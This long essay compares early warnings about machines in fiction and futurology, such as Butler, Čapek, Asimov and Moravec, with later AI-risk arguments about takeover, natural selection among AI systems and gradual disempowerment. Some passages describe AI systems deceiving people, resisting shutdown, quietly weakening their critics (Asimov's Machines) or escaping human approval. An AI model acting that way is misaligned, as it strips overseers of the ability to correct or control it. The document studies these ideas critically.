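# Early warnings about AI in science fiction and futurology, and how they compare with later technical arguments

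## What counts as an early warning, and how to compare it with a technical argument

Long before computer scientists began to research the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), novelists and playwrights imagined machines that replaced, ruled or exterminated their makers. Futurists, who write non-fiction about the future, made similar predictions, as did a few mathematicians and engineers when they addressed the public. Many of these ideas reappear in the academic literature on AI risk that grew up after 2000. The resemblance is easy to overstate, because a novelist can have the machines win without giving the reasons a philosopher would need.

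"Early" here means 1863 to 1993, from Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* to Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Butler, an English writer, sent his piece under a pseudonym as a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Vinge's is a symposium paper by a mathematician who also wrote science fiction. Both dates are somewhat arbitrary. Stories of artificial beings that turn on their makers are much older than Butler, and in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein fears that his creature and a mate would breed a race that destroys humanity. The period starts with Butler because he wrote about machines, rather than a creature of flesh, and about which race would hold supremacy over the earth.

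As for the later date, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes most thought on the subject before the millennium as extremely speculative and places the change in the 2000s. In that decade Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom began to treat future AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The years in between belong to neither period. Much of the discussion in those years was private, on a mailing list of "extropians" (enthusiasts for technology that would extend human life and powers), according to the timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong.

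In this comparison, a technical argument is one that derives what a class of machines would do from stated assumptions about them. A reader who dislikes the conclusion can then look for the faulty assumption. Whether a text qualifies does not depend on its author's profession. The statistician I. J. Good's 1965 essay has a better claim to be a technical argument than its date would suggest, because he reasoned from an explicit premise, that designing machines is an intellectual activity. Alan Turing was more modest in his 1950 paper on thinking machines, conceding in a passage that Burden quotes that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". He defended conjecture as harmless so long as readers can tell it from proven fact.

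### The basic terms

The most important definition is that of existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Terminal harms include death and irreversible damage, such as permanent enslavement, that radically reduces people's chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and its bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defines it more briefly as a risk that threatens the entire future of humanity.

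People can survive an existential catastrophe under this definition. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence twice, once among the disasters that cause extinction and once among those that leave some advanced form of life in a world far poorer than it could have been. A warning in which machines permanently keep humans as contented pets therefore qualifies, as does one in which they massacre humanity.

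The definition also makes risk depend on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people deciding whether to run it could not be sure. By the same standard, a warning about AI may have been reasonable in 1863 or 1920 even if nobody could ever have built the machine it described.

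*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in the critical book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this definition sets an unnecessarily high bar and consigns historical violence on a planetary scale to a lesser category. The objection has some merit. Bostrom does classify a decade of Nazi-style rule as an endurable risk, though he calls it extremely horrible and denies that "endurable" means acceptable. The definition is open to dispute as a ranking of what deserves concern, but it is still useful for sorting stories because it directs attention to whether humanity could ever recover from what happens in them.

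Superintelligence is the modern word for what Good called an ultraintelligent machine, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom's version, which Burden cites, is an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Both definitions concern only performance, so they do not require a robot body, consciousness, or any particular method of construction. In plenty of early fiction, machines that are each only about as clever as a person are dangerous because there are so many of them.

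An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, not people, hold decisive power over the world. It does not have to involve human extinction, as in Butler's letter, where the machines rule and treat their human dependants kindly.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Burden defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The choice of entity matters a good deal. Bostrom describes a small group that controls the first superintelligence, selects its goals and uses it to found a lasting world government. The superintelligence would be perfectly aligned with that group, but the result could still be an existential catastrophe.

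Alignment is difficult partly because nobody writes out a modern AI system's behaviour by hand. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units with adjustable connection strengths called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next word in an immense body of text, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no particular job. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises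 others. The reward may come from human judgements of the answers or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, from a check that the answer is correct. Developers can then turn the model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser and adding software that helps it plan and act in steps. Isaac Asimov's fictional engineers install laws in their robots directly. Developers of language models can also give written instructions, but whether a model follows them depends on what training has done to its weights.

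### Jobs, golems and ships' computers

Many warnings about machines do not concern human survival. The most common are about jobs, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the labour market separately from loss of control over AI. Its evidence on jobs is mixed. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no relation between an occupation's exposure to AI and overall employment, while other research found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. In Bostrom's terms, job displacement is an endurable harm. Earlier waves of automation brought real hardship to the workers they displaced, but many workers later saw strong wage gains.

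A prediction about the loss of work becomes a warning about survival if its author goes on to predict a loss of control, as Good did in 1959. He wrote that machines able to design better machines would make human work unnecessary, and that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

Stories about one dangerous machine are harder to classify. In the best-known version of the golem legend, a rabbi in Prague shapes a man out of clay to protect the Jewish community, and the creature runs wild. It endangers people in the town, but the rabbi takes the life out of it and the rest of the world is unaffected. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills all but one of its crew, and the survivor shuts it down. In both stories the danger is terminal for the victims but local in scope, so neither is a warning of existential risk.

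One test for an early warning is whether the text itself shows how the danger could spread from a single place, such as the golem's town or HAL's ship, to everybody else. Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) passes because its program spreads from computer to computer. Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) also passes, although its robots mean no harm. They interfere in every part of human life to keep people safe, and they lobotomise those who resist. The golem and HAL fail the test. The golem may stand for every servant too strong for its master, and HAL for computers in general, but if that were enough, almost any story about an industrial accident would qualify. Both can still illustrate a single step in a technical argument, such as the difficulty of switching a machine off.

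### Four questions for every warning

Comparing a play with a philosophy paper is only fair if both have to answer the same questions. Four are enough:

- What does the machine want?
- How does it gain power?
- How fast does this happen?
- Why do people fail to stop it?

Saying that a system "wants" an outcome means that it acts to bring that outcome about, and doesn't imply feelings. The system might want revenge, or the literal fulfilment of a careless order. It might gain power by force, by persuasion, or because people hand it over for convenience. The aim and the power have to fit together, because a machine is a threat only if it has both the aim and the power to do something people would not approve of on reflection.

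The speed of the change and the failure to stop the machine also depend on each other. A change that takes an afternoon can succeed against sensible, well-prepared people, but if it takes a century, the author has to explain why several generations let it go on.

Technical authors leave gaps here too. In a short passage on badly programmed superintelligence, Bostrom imagines a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculating device to solve it, killing the person who asked. The machine's goal is clear, but Bostrom openly assumes that it has the power to pursue that goal. He doesn't discuss how quickly this happens or why nobody intervenes, and refers readers elsewhere for a fuller analysis. An example like this is a very short story, and it deserves the same scrutiny as a scene in a play.

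Hindsight can also make an early story seem closer to a later theory than it was. *AI Risk & Opportunity* classifies Williamson's novelette as "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's much later term for a machine achieving its task in an unforeseen and harmful way, and finds "convergent instrumental" goals, also a later term, in Ryan's novel. Williamson certainly described the outcome, but the later label tends to hide the question of whether he had anything like the theory.

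### Twelve works, 1863 to 1993

Most of the works below come from the same timeline and share its bias. Its compiler looked for the first appearance of ideas that later became important, and left out *The Terminator* (1984), judging that it introduced none. One reader objected that the selection was cherry-picked and omitted the sceptics. The compiler asked for examples of criticism from before 1993, and nobody in the discussion offered any. That is a fair answer about sceptics. The larger problem is that the timeline leaves out bad guesses, so it cannot show how often early writers were right.

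Half of the twelve are fiction. The timeline dates *R.U.R.* to its first performance in 1921, although the play was published in 1920.

- 1863: Samuel Butler, *Darwin Among the Machines* (newspaper letter). Machines as the successors of humanity.
- 1872: Samuel Butler, *Erewhon* (novel). A country that has given up its machines.
- 1920: Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.* (play). Revolt of artificial workers.
- 1947: Jack Williamson, *With Folded Hands* (novelette). Protection that amounts to captivity.
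- 1950: Isaac Asimov, *The Evitable Conflict* (short story). Benevolent machines in charge of the world economy.
- 1951: Alan Turing, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory* (talk). Machines that outstrip human thought and take control.
- 1965: I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (essay). Machines that design better machines.
- 1966: D. F. Jones, *Colossus* (novel). An arms race in intelligent computers.
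- 1970: I. J. Good, *Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers* (essay). The weakness of the off switch as a safeguard.
- 1977: Thomas J. Ryan, *The Adolescence of P-1* (novel). A program that spreads and hides.
- 1988: Hans Moravec, *Mind Children* (futurology). Intelligent machines as a danger worth accepting.
- 1993: Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (symposium paper). Superhuman intelligence and the end of the human era.

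## Gradual replacement by machines that people depend on

In Butler's letter to The Press, machines gain supremacy without attacking anybody, because people keep improving them and finding new uses for them. Eventually humans are to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. This scenario does not require the machines to hate people or to make a sudden leap in ability.

### Butler's argument in the letter and the novel

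Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote the letter, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever, and apologised for not knowing enough to sort them into genera and species. Without the jokes, the argument runs as follows:

- Machines evolve under human selection. Their usefulness to people does for them what natural selection does for plants and animals.
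- They improve far faster than organisms do. Butler asks his readers to compare the lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day.
- People depend on machines more and more, and spend more of their lives tending and developing them.
- So the time will come when machines hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

"The Book of the Machines", the part of *Erewhon* that grew out of the letter, is written as a treatise by a scholar from that imaginary country. He fears how fast machines are turning into something else, rather than any machine that already exists, and he wants people to check this change while they still can. To show how much people already depend on machines, he imagines that every machine vanishes overnight, including every knife and piece of clothing, and that people forget how to make more. He reckons that the human race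 would be extinct in six weeks.

In the letter, machines also depend on people. They cannot feed or repair themselves or reproduce without human help, so they would fare at least as badly without people as people would without farm animals. Butler concludes that machines will treat people kindly because they need them. But this holds only while the need lasts, and he says machines may one day develop reproductive organs of their own, which people are doing their best to bring about. Much of the later literature is about how machines would treat people once they no longer needed them.

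Dependence alone does not give machines supremacy, since people also depend on rice and rain without being ruled by them. Butler's conclusion follows only if people hand machines decisions as well as work. He partly addresses this by saying that inventors are giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that will serve them as intellect has served humanity. He had few examples to cite in 1863, when a self-acting machine meant something like a steam engine with a governor to keep its speed steady.

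Butler's remedy is "war to the death". People should destroy every machine of every sort and return to the primeval condition of the race. If anyone objects that this is impossible, Butler answers that the objection proves people are already slaves. This is clever but unfair, because it treats every possible reply as confirmation. In *Erewhon* the people do carry out the plan, though it leads to civil war. They destroy all inventions of the previous 271 years, a cutoff they choose after years of arguing about whether to spare a mangle popular with washerwomen. The mangle is a joke, but deciding which machines are dangerous is a real difficulty, and modern proposals to pause AI development raise it too.

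### Whether Butler meant it

Some early reviewers took the machine chapters as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, Butler denied this and professed "the most profound admiration" for the theory. He hinted that "such an example of the specious misuse of analogy" was more naturally aimed at a different book, which he declined to name.

Samuel Butler was more open in private. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, as summarised by the Darwin Correspondence Project, he explains that he only wanted to show how a writer can defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity, some distortion and a departure from strict scientific method. The project identifies the unnamed book as *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler compared God's government in the Bible with the order of nature to argue that both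 had the same author. Samuel Butler later told Darwin that the new edition set him straight about "having intended no villainy by the machines".

Butler's disclaimer is strong evidence of what he meant, though he was writing to Darwin, whom he admired and feared he had offended. *Notes on the Argument-Structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the Machines'* interprets the text as a satire of careless analogies between minds and machines. An essay assignment from MIT OpenCourseWare has students consider whether to take the disclaimer at face value, given that Darwin himself relied heavily on analogy.

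In a 1901 preface, Butler recalled that he had rewritten and enlarged the letter in 1865 for a London paper, and then again for his novel *Erewhon*, which suggests that it was more than a passing joke. He had also written a second newspaper article that looked at machines from another point of view and led him to a theory of living things, which he published in 1877 and still thought "quite sound" in 1901. In *Erewhon*, an opponent of the machine-breakers argues that machines are extra limbs kept outside the body. Butler was probably serious about the kinship of machines and organisms, but not at all serious about the war against machines.

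An argument can be sound even if its author was joking, but Butler's explanation to Darwin shows where this one can be challenged. A watch descends from a clock in the sense that watchmakers learned from clockmakers. That does not mean that clocks compete, reproduce or replace humans, and a modern version of the argument has to establish each of those things without relying on the word "evolution".

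### Later storytellers

George Eliot imagined a bleaker outcome than Butler did. In "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the narrator marvels at a machine that weighs gold coins and sorts out the light ones. His friend Trost is confident that machines will always need people to look after them. In reply, the narrator imagines machines that repair and reproduce themselves. He argues that people will by then have grown feeble from having nothing to do, and that natural selection will eliminate them.

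The machines that replace people in Eliot's version are also unconscious. Butler's machines had serene minds, free from envy and regret, so a reader could almost be glad to lose to them. In Eliot's, the planet may fill with intricate activity that nobody experiences, and her narrator suggests that consciousness might even be useless cargo that slows its owner down. Most later robot stories treat ability and consciousness as going together, but Eliot separates them, since a machine can be good enough at its work to displace people without having any inner life.

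E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) explains better than Butler does why people might let such a change continue for generations. Everybody lives alone in an underground room, where the Machine supplies food, air and music, and people talk to each other through screens. Nobody understands the whole Machine, because each technician knows only his own part. When the music develops a fault, people complain to a committee, which does nothing useful, and after a while they stop noticing the fault. Then the apparatus that makes the repairs breaks down too. The Machine stops and its inhabitants die, leaving a few exiles on the surface.

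The Machine has no ambition and no enemies, but Kuno, the story's young rebel, tells his mother that people have become like blood corpuscles in its arteries, and that it would let them die if it could work without them. Forster also adds a danger that Butler only touched on, which is that a society can lose the skill to run its machines long before the machines can run themselves. Such a society is fragile even if no artificial intelligence ever appears.

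John W. Campbell, an American magazine writer who later became an influential science fiction editor, wrote two stories about machines taking over from people, with opposite morals. In "The Last Evolution" (1932), invaders from space destroy humanity, and humanity's loyal machines design higher beings of pure force that defeat the invaders and inherit the solar system. Campbell presents this as sad but fitting. In "The Machine" (1935), published under the name Don A. Stuart, a benevolent machine has taken over all work. It concludes that its care is ruining people, so it leaves without being asked, and many of them cannot cope. By then only the machine can end the dependence, so people are rescued by luck.

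In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers called the Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, worries about small mistakes in their work. The losses fall on people linked to the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines, and Byerley suspects the Society of disobeying the Machines' instructions to discredit them. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, tells him that the mistakes are deliberate. The Machines have extended the first of Asimov's Three Laws, which forbids harm to a human being, to protect humanity as a whole. They regard their own survival as necessary to human welfare, so they weaken their opponents without telling anyone, to spare people distress.

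Byerley is horrified. Calvin answers that humanity never controlled its future, because economic forces and the struggle for resources always decided it. She has a point about the past, but droughts and market crashes limited people's choices without singling out those who objected. The Machines do single them out, which removes the chance of a later change of mind. If the Machines have misjudged what is good for humanity, nobody is left in a position to correct them. Asimov leaves the reader to decide whether the outcome, which includes real peace and plenty, is a happy one.

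### Two futurists who expected people to lose

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that intelligent machines threaten human existence however benevolent they are, because they can live in the same ecological niche as people. Even a machine only as clever as a person would have large advantages in any competition. Moravec still recommends going ahead with them, because he thinks humanity has little choice. Sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will strike or the sun will swell, and he argues that a large and capable culture can deal with such dangers better than a small one. If that culture grows fast enough, it has some chance of surviving forever.

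The arithmetic behind that last claim is correct. A culture's long-run safety depends on how quickly the danger falls. If the chance of destruction stays at 1 per cent every century, the culture's chance of survival falls towards zero over enough centuries. If growth halves that danger each century, the risks add up to only about 2 per cent over all future time.

The risks from asteroids and the sun don't support haste as well as Moravec supposed. Large asteroids are rare and the sun will stay stable for a very long time, so waiting fifty years would add little risk compared with what building the machines badly could add. Moravec also forecasts that human culture will survive but people will give way to their "mind children", whom he regards as heirs. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, so replacing people with a thriving robot civilisation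 might not count as a catastrophe under its wording, though it would to anyone who cares whether people survive.

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, was gloomier. In *March of the Machines*, published in 1997, a little after the early period ends, he predicts that humanity will become "merely an insignificant historical dot". He argues that economic incentives will drive automation and that arms races will push military robots towards greater independence. He also explains how machines that can modify themselves might acquire a wish to survive without anyone giving them one. Some will happen to change in that direction, and those will be harder to switch off.

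The publisher promised in its blurb that robots with the brain power of cats would arrive within five years, and none did. Warwick also weakened his case by suggesting that the chess computer Deep Blue had deliberately let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match. His critics V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva replied in 2000 that machines are man-made human organs and only extend what people do. They added that if some machines rebelled, people could use others against them. Butler's Erewhonian who thought of machines as limbs held nearly the same view. The view holds for a tool that a person directs from moment to moment, but it becomes less convincing as the tool makes more of the decisions.

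### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued for Butler's premise about selection without comparing machines to living bodies. His *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must vary, later members must resemble the earlier ones they come from, and some variants must spread more than others. These conditions don't require biological bodies or sexual reproduction. Hendrycks concludes that AI systems already meet them, because different companies build different systems, new versions borrow code, data and behaviour from old ones, and users adopt the versions that serve them best.

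An equation by the population geneticist George Price gives the idea a precise form. If copies resemble their originals exactly, the change in the average level of a trait over one round of copying is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is how much of the trait a system has, w is how many copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average number of copies. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer.

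Suppose half of all AI purchasing agents ask a person before they spend money and half do not. Asking takes time, so firms favor the agents that do not ask, and each round of copying triples their number relative to those that do. The share that asks falls from a half to a quarter after one round, a tenth after two and one in twenty-eight after three. Human approval becomes rare even though nobody decided to abolish it and no agent has the goal of escaping it.

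Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour traits worse than impatience. Systems may spread because they deceive people, gather resources or make themselves hard to remove. He calls such behaviour selfish in the biologist's sense, which concerns only how behaviour affects the spread of copies. He also doubts that the processes that made animals cooperate would protect people, since advanced AI systems would have little kinship with humans and might gain little from trading with them. His remedies include designing systems with better objectives and building institutions that reward cooperation.

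The argument is weakest on the sign of the covariance, which determines whether selection favours or disfavours a trait. Meeting Lewontin's conditions shows only that selection will happen. Hendrycks gives reasons to expect it to favour bad traits, mainly that competitors under pressure cut corners. Whether those reasons outweigh customers' preference for well-behaved products depends on markets, so we can't settle it with biology.

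### Gradual disempowerment

Butler thought the machines would be kind as long as they needed people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies much the same idea to human institutions. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to miss because it has always been present. If AI systems do the work instead, people lose some of their means of steering institutions, and institutions lose much of their reason to look after people, even if no AI system seeks power.

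Consumers buy about 70 per cent of what the United States produces, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of national income for over a century. People can buy coffee because strangers find it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew it, and they have the money mainly because they do useful work themselves. AI could break this exchange by replacing human workers. Firms that insist on close human supervision will lose business to firms that don't. Companies can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers of people must also comply with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes. As workers come to expect automation, they stop training for the threatened jobs, which makes automation even more necessary.

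Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this outcome. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while they direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. The problem may be hard to foresee, because in the paper's simplified model wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete.

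Owning shares in the machines could solve the problem for a time, but the solution might not last. The paper cites Beren Millidge's counterexample of the English landed aristocracy, who owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. They did not starve, however, so the example is much better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

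The argument about culture is that AI could remove a limit on how harmful ideas can become. Ideas, customs and ideologies compete for human attention, and harmful ones can spread widely, but those that destroy the people who hold them tend to die out too. AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to cultural works. If they came to carry a culture among themselves, an ideology could survive the ruin of its human believers. People have good reasons to give AI a role in culture, because it offers more patience and affection than other people do. In a milder outcome, human culture would resemble many Indigenous cultures in North America today, which produce remarkable art but have little influence over the states around them.

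The evidence here is thin. The paper's main example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its conversations, the text entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through public text. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, and Kulveit and colleagues agree that it did little harm.

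The step concerning states has more historical support. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices, and this need has pushed them to provide schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, and if it also automated its police and army, it would no longer have to worry that officers and soldiers might refuse an order or side with a crowd. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret might become too complicated for citizens to use without AI help. Elections could continue while all of this happened. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so strong institutions may survive even when easy revenue removes one pressure on a government.

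Economies, cultures and states ordinarily restrain one another, so a failure in one need not be fatal. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that their influence on one another can spread harm as easily as it protects against it. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also shift it to another. If the state supports workers who lose their wages, the economic damage is smaller, but the government no longer depends on their taxes and they now depend on its payments.

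The paper suggests measuring the loss of influence, for instance by tracking the share of national income that AI produces and the share of large corporate decisions that AI makes. It also proposes mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Limiting AI means giving up valuable output, so companies and countries have a reason to evade the limits, and the paper treats them mostly as stopgaps. It says nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

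*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* lists gradual loss of control separately from a deliberate seizure of power, classifying it as unintentional and as the product of many systems together. This limits what safety work can achieve, because a developer can test a single model for deception, but no test of a single model will show that a country's tax revenue no longer depends on its citizens.

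### Where the argument could fail

One objection is that machines do not reproduce by themselves. The scholar in *Erewhon* replies that red clover needs the bumblebee in order to breed, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. The reply is stronger for software, which can be copied with one command, but people still build and maintain the chips and power stations that software needs. Unlike a bumblebee, a person can also understand the arrangement and refuse to take part. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the argument, but it does add a condition to the worst version, in which humanity dies out and the machines carry on. For that to happen, automation would have to reach every industry that the machines need. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, describes such a self-sufficient economy, and in 2024 he estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually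 cedes control and dies out. This is one researcher's judgement, and others could reasonably give a far lower figure.

Buyers also select for obedience. They return software that ignores instructions, much as breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that suited them. This is a good answer to Warwick, who describes machines drifting towards a will to survive as though nobody were choosing between them. It is only a partial answer to Hendrycks, because buyers select for what they can observe, and a system that only appears obedient may sell just as well. It hardly addresses gradual disempowerment, because a perfectly obedient AI system that replaces a tax clerk, a soldier or a journalist obeys whoever owns it. Millions of such systems can each follow their instructions while the population as a whole loses its bargaining power. Butler's scholar saw something of this when he warned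 that the servant becomes the master by steps too small to notice.

The objection that institutions can change course is harder to answer. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process, and that they portray people as onlookers. In practice, people contest new technology: English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the weavers were. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's government tightly controls both the technology and public debate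 about it. Jedlička therefore expects many different paths, some of which reverse, and thinks a uniform global slide is unlikely.

He is right that the gradual scenarios are too smooth, but less fair in suggesting that they leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly why people would not notice the change and coordinate to stop it. They answer that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, that automated policing may prevent effective protest, and that countries which hold back will fall behind those which don't. Their answer depends most on the last claim, which has the least support. It assumes that handing power to AI makes a country stronger in every way that matters, and soon enough that cautious countries suffer for holding back.

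Jedlička's history is not very reassuring either, since he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that the power looms stayed. He also forecasts that serious conflict could arise between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has pushed aside.

Both sides underestimate how much timing matters. Strikes and mutinies work because employers need their workers and governments need their soldiers, so resistance is most likely to succeed before machines have replaced many of these people. In the wage model, this is also when pay is still rising and people have the least reason to resist.

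## Hostile machines in fiction, indifferent machines in technical argument

In Butler's future, people gradually give up their dominance to machines without a fight. The more familiar story is the revolt, in which machines try to exterminate their makers. Critics of AI risk often have this story in mind when they dismiss the subject as science fiction, and researchers who worry about the risk are usually just as eager to distance themselves from it. But the machines in the famous revolt stories have very different motives, and some of those motives withstand criticism better than others.

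### Why the machines rebel

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus*, Victor Frankenstein's creature is lonely. He starts out with kind feelings towards people, but they respond with disgust. He tells Victor that his vices "are the children of a forced solitude that I abhor", and that if he cannot inspire love he will cause fear. He asks for a mate as ugly as himself and promises that the two of them will live on acorns and berries in the wilds of South America. Victor sees some justice in this and agrees.

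Victor changes his mind in Orkney, with the second creature half finished. He doesn't know what she will be like, and she might be far more malignant than the first. She will be able to think for herself, so she might refuse to honour "a compact made before her creation". The pair might hate each other. If they don't, they will have children, and their descendants might threaten the existence of the human species. Victor tears her to pieces. He doesn't need to believe that she would be hostile, because he cannot tell in advance and a mistake would harm the whole of humanity.

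Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is about a computer that hates humanity. AM, which grew out of the great powers' war machines, has killed everybody except five people, whom it has kept alive and tortured for 109 years. The narrator explains that people gave AM a mind but nothing to do with it. AM cannot go anywhere or belong anywhere, so it takes revenge on the species that made it. He also says that machines have always had an innate loathing for their soft, weak makers, but he doesn't explain where that loathing comes from.

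In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future says that Skynet, an American defence computer, came to see all people as a threat and decided to exterminate them. The 1991 sequel adds that its operators had panicked and tried to switch it off. In *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), Amnon Eden of the Sapience Project, a think tank, describes Skynet as malevolent and the film's scenario as irrational. The killer robots that hunt people through the ruins are indeed a clumsy way to exterminate a species, but Eden is less fair about the motive, because a machine with any plans has a reason to stop people who are about to switch it off.

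In the Wachowskis' film *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people unconscious in pods and use their bodies to generate electricity. They began doing this after people blackened the sky to cut off their solar power. Eden calls this purpose highly unlikely, and the physics supports him, since a human body gives back less energy than it takes in as food. One of the machines' agents, a program called Smith, loathes humanity, but the system as a whole keeps people much as farmers keep hens, for what they produce.

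### Labour and profit in *R.U.R.*

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) brought the word "robot" into English, but its robots are artificial organisms, not computers. They look like people and wear out after about twenty years. In the English version of 1923, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the factory mixes artificial living matter in a kneading trough, grows livers and brains in vats, and weaves nerves in a spinning mill. Old Rossum, the physiologist who discovered the substance, wanted to prove God unnecessary by making people. Young Rossum, an engineer, wanted cheap labour, so he left out everything a worker can do without, such as feeling happy or playing the piano.

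The result is a being with great intelligence and no desires. Sulla, a robot typist who knows four languages, is willing to let the staff cut her open, since she would only stop moving. Čapek does not assume that a clever machine will want power, so he has to explain how his robots came to want it, and he gives several causes.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, robots who feel no pain break their fingers in the machinery, so Dr Gall, the head of the experimental department, sets out to give them pain nerves. Later he also changes the "irritability" of a few hundred robots for Helena, the general manager's wife, who hopes that robots will not hate people if they are a little more human. Radius, a robot with one of Gall's improved brains, works in the library so that he can read everything. He comes to despise people for only giving orders, and announces that he wants to be their master. He trembles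 when Gall threatens him with the stamping mill, where the factory destroys faulty robots.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, a year after the robots have massacred humanity, the last man alive asks them why they did it. Radius, one of their leaders, replies that slaughter and domination are necessary if you want to be a human being, and tells him to read history. By this account the robots got their ambition from people, partly through alterations made by the scientist Dr. Gall and partly by studying humans. Čapek leaves some doubt, because a few robots were already throwing down their work and gnashing their teeth ten years before the massacre, when Gall hadn't yet altered any.

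The play is at least as much about the makers. In fifteen years the price of a robot has fallen from $10,000 to $150. A robot costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run and replaces two and a half workmen, so factories that do not buy robots will go under. Domin, the general manager, admits that every worker in the world will lose his job, but promises that ten years later goods will cost practically nothing and people will live only to perfect themselves.

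Ten years later, American workers have rebelled and smashed robots, and people have armed the robots against them. Governments have bought robots as soldiers and used them to start wars. Women have stopped having children, which Gall connects with people becoming superfluous. The universities petition for limits on production because they expect humanity to die out. The company's shareholders refuse, while governments want larger armies and manufacturers keep ordering robots. Nobody dares to demand a complete stop, and Gall thinks the public would stone anyone who tried, because robots are so convenient.

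With the house surrounded, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Alquist, the builder, blames the shareholders' dividends. Domin is indignant because he never cared about dividends and only wanted to free people from drudgery and poverty. Busman, the business manager, says that demand, not management, controlled the output. They all have a point, because profits kept the factory open, Domin's idealism gave him a reason to ignore the damage, and the customers would have been furious if he had stopped.

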